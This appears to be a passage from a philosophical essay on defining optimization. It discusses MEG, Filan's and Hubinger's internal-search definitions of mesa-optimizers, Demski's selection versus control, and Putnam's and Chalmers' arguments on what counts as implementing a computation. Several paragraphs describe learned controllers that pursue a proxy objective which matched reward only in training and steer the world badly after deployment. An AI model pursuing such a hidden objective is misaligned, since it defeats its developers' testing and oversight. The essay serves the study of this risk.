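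Dependence on an observer becomes arbitrary when the verdict changes without changing any prediction. MacDermott and colleagues find an example in an earlier causal method for discovering agents. The method finds an agent in a diagram of the mouse and the cheese if the person drawing it labels some of the variables as mechanisms, but not if the same person draws essentially the same system without those labels. Unlike the disagreement between the two observers of the robot, the difference between these diagrams can't be tested.

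A goal that has predicted a system's behaviour well so far may still fail to predict it in new circumstances. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one turns left at the start and then spends its time in another part of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances might separate true goals from ones that only happened to fit its behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

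Shah raised a related problem in the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who worry that an AI system will behave in some new and dangerous way after its release often say this is because it will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, this answer doesn't explain the behaviour, because we can still ask why the stance should predict it reliably. Sugar's propensity to dissolve raised the same difficulty, and the explanation there came from what sugar is made of.

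## Looking for optimization inside the system

We can explain why sugar dissolves by studying its molecules, without waiting for it to dissolve. Filan wanted a definition of optimization that works the same way, so a programmer could check an algorithm before running it.

He had a practical reason. Suppose programmers test many controllers (programs that take in observations and return actions) and keep the one that earns the most reward. That controller may choose actions by how well they score on a different measure, which happened to agree with the reward during the tests. If nobody notices, it could steer the world toward a bad outcome once it is in use. With a definition that requires watching the controller at work, the programmers would discover the problem too late.

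Filan gives the example of gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves an estimate in the direction that increases a function fastest. He can tell from the procedure that each step improves the function's value a little. This inference needs some care, because Flint's square-root program uses the same method downhill, and from an estimate of 30 each step makes the estimate worse. In a later review of his own post, Filan stood by it but wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted.

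The commenter who imagined a rock in an otherwise empty universe also preferred to define optimization by the computation a system does. The commenter first proposed that an agent optimizes if it uses abstractions to plan towards a goal. The commenter admitted that this definition rules out evolution and would probably have to be broader, but thought a vague definition that was right was better than a precise one that was wrong. Ruling out evolution is a serious problem, though, because nearly everyone counts evolution as an optimizer.

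### Searching for what scores high

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on some objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar. The definition classifies a system by the algorithm it physically carries out, not by how its outputs depend on its inputs.

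Looking inside the system deals with orderings made to fit the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a brick arguably has a "behavioral objective", an objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. For a brick, this objective might assign 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else. But the brick doesn't contain this objective or use it to compare possible actions, so it isn't an optimizer. The bottle cap and the liver fail to qualify as optimizers for the same reason.

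| System | Does it try out alternatives? | Does it contain the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a box | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | No | No |
| Stockfish | Yes, possible lines of play | Yes, a function that scores positions |
| Natural selection | Yes, variants of organisms | Not in any particular place |
| Flint's square-root program | Yes, one estimate after another | Only the formula for its slope |
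| Program that finds a maximum by algebra | No | Yes |

The definition classifies the rock and Stockfish correctly, and it gives a clear reason for excluding the ball. Natural selection is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimizer that produced human brains, but only in an analogy that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny. Nothing in the living world stores a formula for fitness, so the definition, taken literally, excludes natural selection. The square-root program should probably count as an optimizer, since anyone who has the slope can work out the function, except for a constant that doesn't affect where the minimum is. But then "explicitly represented" has to include functions that we must work out.

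Defining optimization as a search inside the system may also include too much. A sieve tests each pebble against the size of its holes, lets the small ones through, and would select different pebbles if it had a different mesh, so one could say that it searches a heap for pebbles that meet a built-in criterion. We could answer that a sieve isn't looking for anything, but then we need to know what looking is, which the definition was supposed to explain.

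### Do people search?

Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer produced by another optimizer a "mesa-optimizer", and people are their main natural example. They contrast people with plants, which in their view just follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. The LessWrong post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that people don't meet the definition either. Its author suggests in the comments that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when making a decision. By then, rules of thumb have already eliminated most options, and there is little reason to think that the brain compares the remaining few by an explicit objective function.

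One commenter replied that some human optimization is certainly explicit, such as working out how to get out of debt. The commenter then imagined a prisoner who reads and socializes for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour planning an escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. If the layers fail independently, a prisoner who would only walk through an open door has about one chance in 100,000 of finding all five open. The planner will arrange for all five to fail together. So we should ask whether search explains an appreciable part of what someone does, even if it doesn't explain everything. This test seems right, and it lets people count as optimizers some of the time.

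The participants didn't settle what "explicit" means. One asked whether an objective stored in the connections between neurons would count. The post's author answered that information is explicit if it is easy to extract, and predicted that extracting a consistent objective from a human brain would be very hard. On this reading, the definition depends on the observer, which it was supposed to avoid. People could become optimizers when neuroscience improves, without any change in their brains.

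### Steering without searching

A system can also pursue a goal effectively without any search. The same post describes a small neural network that collects keys in a maze. It follows the wall when it sees no key and moves towards a key when it sees one. The network only applies this rule, though somebody watching might assume that it plans its route.

A more extreme case is a program that plays the chess ending of king and rook against king from a table that lists a winning move for every winnable position. It never considers alternatives, yet it wins from any of these positions, even if we move the pieces between turns. With a large enough table, a program could in principle steer towards a goal centuries away. Such a program would count as a success under both Flint's definition and Yudkowsky's measure in bits, but the search definition excludes it because it only looks up moves, though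 whoever compiled the table may have searched for them. Excluding it is reasonable if we want to know where the search took place, but doesn't help an opponent who needs to know how well the program plays.

In an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Hubinger explains why it matters where the search happens. If a system that searches and one that follows rules of thumb get the same results in training, we can't tell them apart by watching them only there, but they may behave very differently in new situations. Hubinger also wants to estimate how often training produces optimizers. Training favours some internal structures over others, so he needs to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

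But his paper assumes that search gives a system a coherent objective, while acknowledging in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The table suggests that search isn't necessary, since the program that uses the table pursues checkmate as coherently as anything could.

### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) partly in response to the search definition, which in his view covers only half of what people mean by optimization. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. It can try any candidate at any time, trying one doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as steering a heat-seeking missile, gets a single attempt. Each turn changes which turns are still possible, and by the time the full result is known, it is too late to change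 it.

A selection process comes with its own candidates and objective, so we can compare its output with a candidate drawn at random. The missile follows only one path, so to say how well it steered, we have to decide what other paths it could have taken and what an unguided missile would have done. We may also have to infer its objective. An observer can therefore choose a flattering ordering or baseline much more freely for a controller than for a selection process.

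Demski still doesn't want to reserve the word "optimization" for selection, because that would exclude plants. He compares a plant to a very complex thermostat. The plant has no apparent target stored anywhere, but it achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings. A guided missile might have a simple model of its target's position and steer by a formula, without comparing plans. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it. Its search picks moves that look good in its model of the game, but we judge its play by the real game, where every move affects the result.

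Demski has no formal version of the distinction, and his attempts to find one run into exceptions. Selection usually gets better feedback than control, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A more promising idea is that every outcome along the way matters in control, while only the end result matters in selection. This correctly classifies a program that chooses between slot machines as a controller, since each bad choice costs money. But it also seems to classify natural selection as a controller, which Demski thinks is clearly wrong. He ends by considering whether selection and control are two ways to analyse a system rather than two kinds of system.

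Another way to include plants and thermostats is to say that optimization happens wherever there is a feedback loop, as one contributor proposed in another discussion. Someone else replied with the example of a planet that has plenty of water. Snow makes the planet's surface more reflective, so it absorbs less heat, gets colder and has more snow. This is a feedback loop, but it is doubtful that the planet is optimizing for snow.

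We could exclude the snow by counting only loops that correct deviations, as a thermostat does. But then all optimization would consist of keeping something steady, and a person who always wants more money wouldn't qualify. The proposal also doesn't easily cover guess-and-check search, where finding one improvement doesn't help find the next, or a fixed policy that steers towards a distant goal it never measures. Its author accepted all these as optimization and said a feedback loop was just the closest general model available, but as a definition it is both too broad and too narrow.

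### Is an internal model the difference?

The comparison between a bacterium moving towards sugar and a bubble rising through boiling water came up again in a discussion of how the two differ internally. One contributor answered that some bacteria try different directions and periodically check the concentration of sugar. Chemical states inside the cell serve as a very simple model of its surroundings and affect where it goes next. The bubble has nothing like this and just reacts to the pressure around it.

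Another contributor set a higher standard, arguing that evolution has optimized the bacterium but that only animals that plan using internal representations of the world do any optimizing themselves. When asked whether a fish, a sea cucumber or a plant would qualify, the contributor suggested changing what the organism is rewarded for and seeing whether it changes its strategy persistently, even when the reward is absent. This test is useful, but it detects learning, so a chess program that never learns from its games would fail it.

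An internal model distinguishes the bacterium from the bubble, but it can't separate optimizers from everything else in general. A thermometer has an internal state that tracks its surroundings, yet it optimizes nothing. Natural selection, as the first contributor noted, has no model separate from the organisms themselves. The bacterium's chemical record matters because it affects when the bacterium changes direction. If we could alter the record so that sugar seemed to be getting scarcer, the bacterium should turn sooner.

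### Can a rock search?

All these proposals assume that we can tell what a physical state represents. Stockfish's scores are stored as electric charges in a computer's memory, and the charges alone don't show which side is winning. If an observer can interpret them however they like, the original objection applies to computations just as it did to orderings.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Take one that alternates between two states, A and B, and watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07:

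1. The rock is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from outside keep affecting it.
2. Call the rock's physical states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes *a*, and those during the other three *b*.
3. The rock then goes through *abababa*, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA.

The same method works for any other sequence of states, including one a search program might go through. John Searle similarly argued that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. So the rock in its box could count as searching for good chess moves if the observer is allowed to label its states after watching it.

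One reply is that the computation comes entirely from the labels. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive whole numbers could "implement" any computation in this way if we match step 1 with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on. The matching just lists the steps of the computation. A penalty for description length would count against such a matching, as it does against an ordering that names one string of coin flips.

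Chalmers replies instead that to carry out a computation, a system must do more than pass through the right states once. For every rule of the automaton, it must be true that if the system were in a state labelled P, it would go on to a state labelled with P's successor. The rock fails this condition because a slightly different draught at 12:03 might have sent it into a state with no label, and because nothing determines what it would do in states that the automaton has but the actual run never reached.

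### The table player in disguise

Requiring the right responses to unrealized states isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we can label the clock's states as one run of the automaton. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, we can use the dial at 2 for a run that starts from one of them, and so on. The object then follows all the automaton's rules, so Chalmers accepts that any object with a clock and a dial carries out every automaton that has no input. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. They are also too simple to describe a chess program, which has to respond to its opponent.

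When an automaton has inputs, the rock no longer implements it, because the rock doesn't give the right responses. But Chalmers finds that a system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs to the same inputs, however different their workings are meant to be. In his example, a machine with a dial and an input record that always outputs zero would also count as a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer.

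This would defeat the search definition. If the program that plays from a table kept a record of the game and had a dial, it would count as carrying out any search program that made the same moves at the same times, so we would again be judging systems by their behaviour.

Chalmers avoids this by using automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts' values. In a search program, the position being examined, the candidate move and the best score so far are stored in different places in memory, and each could have had a different value. The table player has no parts that would respond correctly to such changes.

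The new condition could still give a false positive if every part of a system recorded the previous state of every other part, but the system would have to grow very fast. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks such systems shouldn't count even in principle, but he leaves open what further condition would exclude them.

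### What the parts would do

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open system goes through the states that an automaton passes through on one run of a program (the run's trace). Bishop is arguing against the idea that a computer could have psychological states. It may indeed seem odd for someone's present experience to depend on what their brain would have done in circumstances that never arose.

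The same dependence makes sense for optimization. A recording of Stockfish's best game has the right trace, but it would have continued unchanged if the opponent had played another move. That is a good reason to say the recording isn't trying to win.

The reply to Putnam therefore relies on dispositions, as the behavioural criteria do. Flint asks what a whole system would do if we disturbed it, and Chalmers asks what its parts would do if they were in other states. When we look inside a system, we still have to ask what would happen, but we can ask it about more things. We could still check a program before it runs, as Filan hopes, because source code largely consists of instructions about what to do in each case.

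The same kind of question can help locate an optimizer. *Optimizer*, a short reference page on the term, compares two states of a system that differ only in one region. If one leads to optimization and the other doesn't, that is good evidence for attributing the optimization to that region. The page warns that changing several parts together may have a different effect from changing each alone. Two further difficulties are that we must already know which outcome involves optimization, and that in the mopper's case the test would point to the liver as well as the brain.

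We also need dispositions to find out what an internal objective is about. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger imagines training a system on small mazes with a green arrow at each exit. Suppose we inspect the system and find a state that marks where it is heading. During training, this state would mark the exit and the arrow equally well, so we can't tell from its history which of them it represents. We can find out by moving the arrow away from the exit and seeing which one the state follows, or by working out from the code what would happen if we did. The same method distinguished the cleaning robot's goal from a habit.

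Looking inside a system can show how it would respond to changes we haven't tried. Suppose stalemate counted as a win for the player who brings it about. In a simple ending, a program that searches every line to its end would need one changed instruction to play for stalemate as well as checkmate. The program with the table would keep playing by the old rules until someone recalculated the table, even though nobody could have told the two programs apart by their moves before the change.
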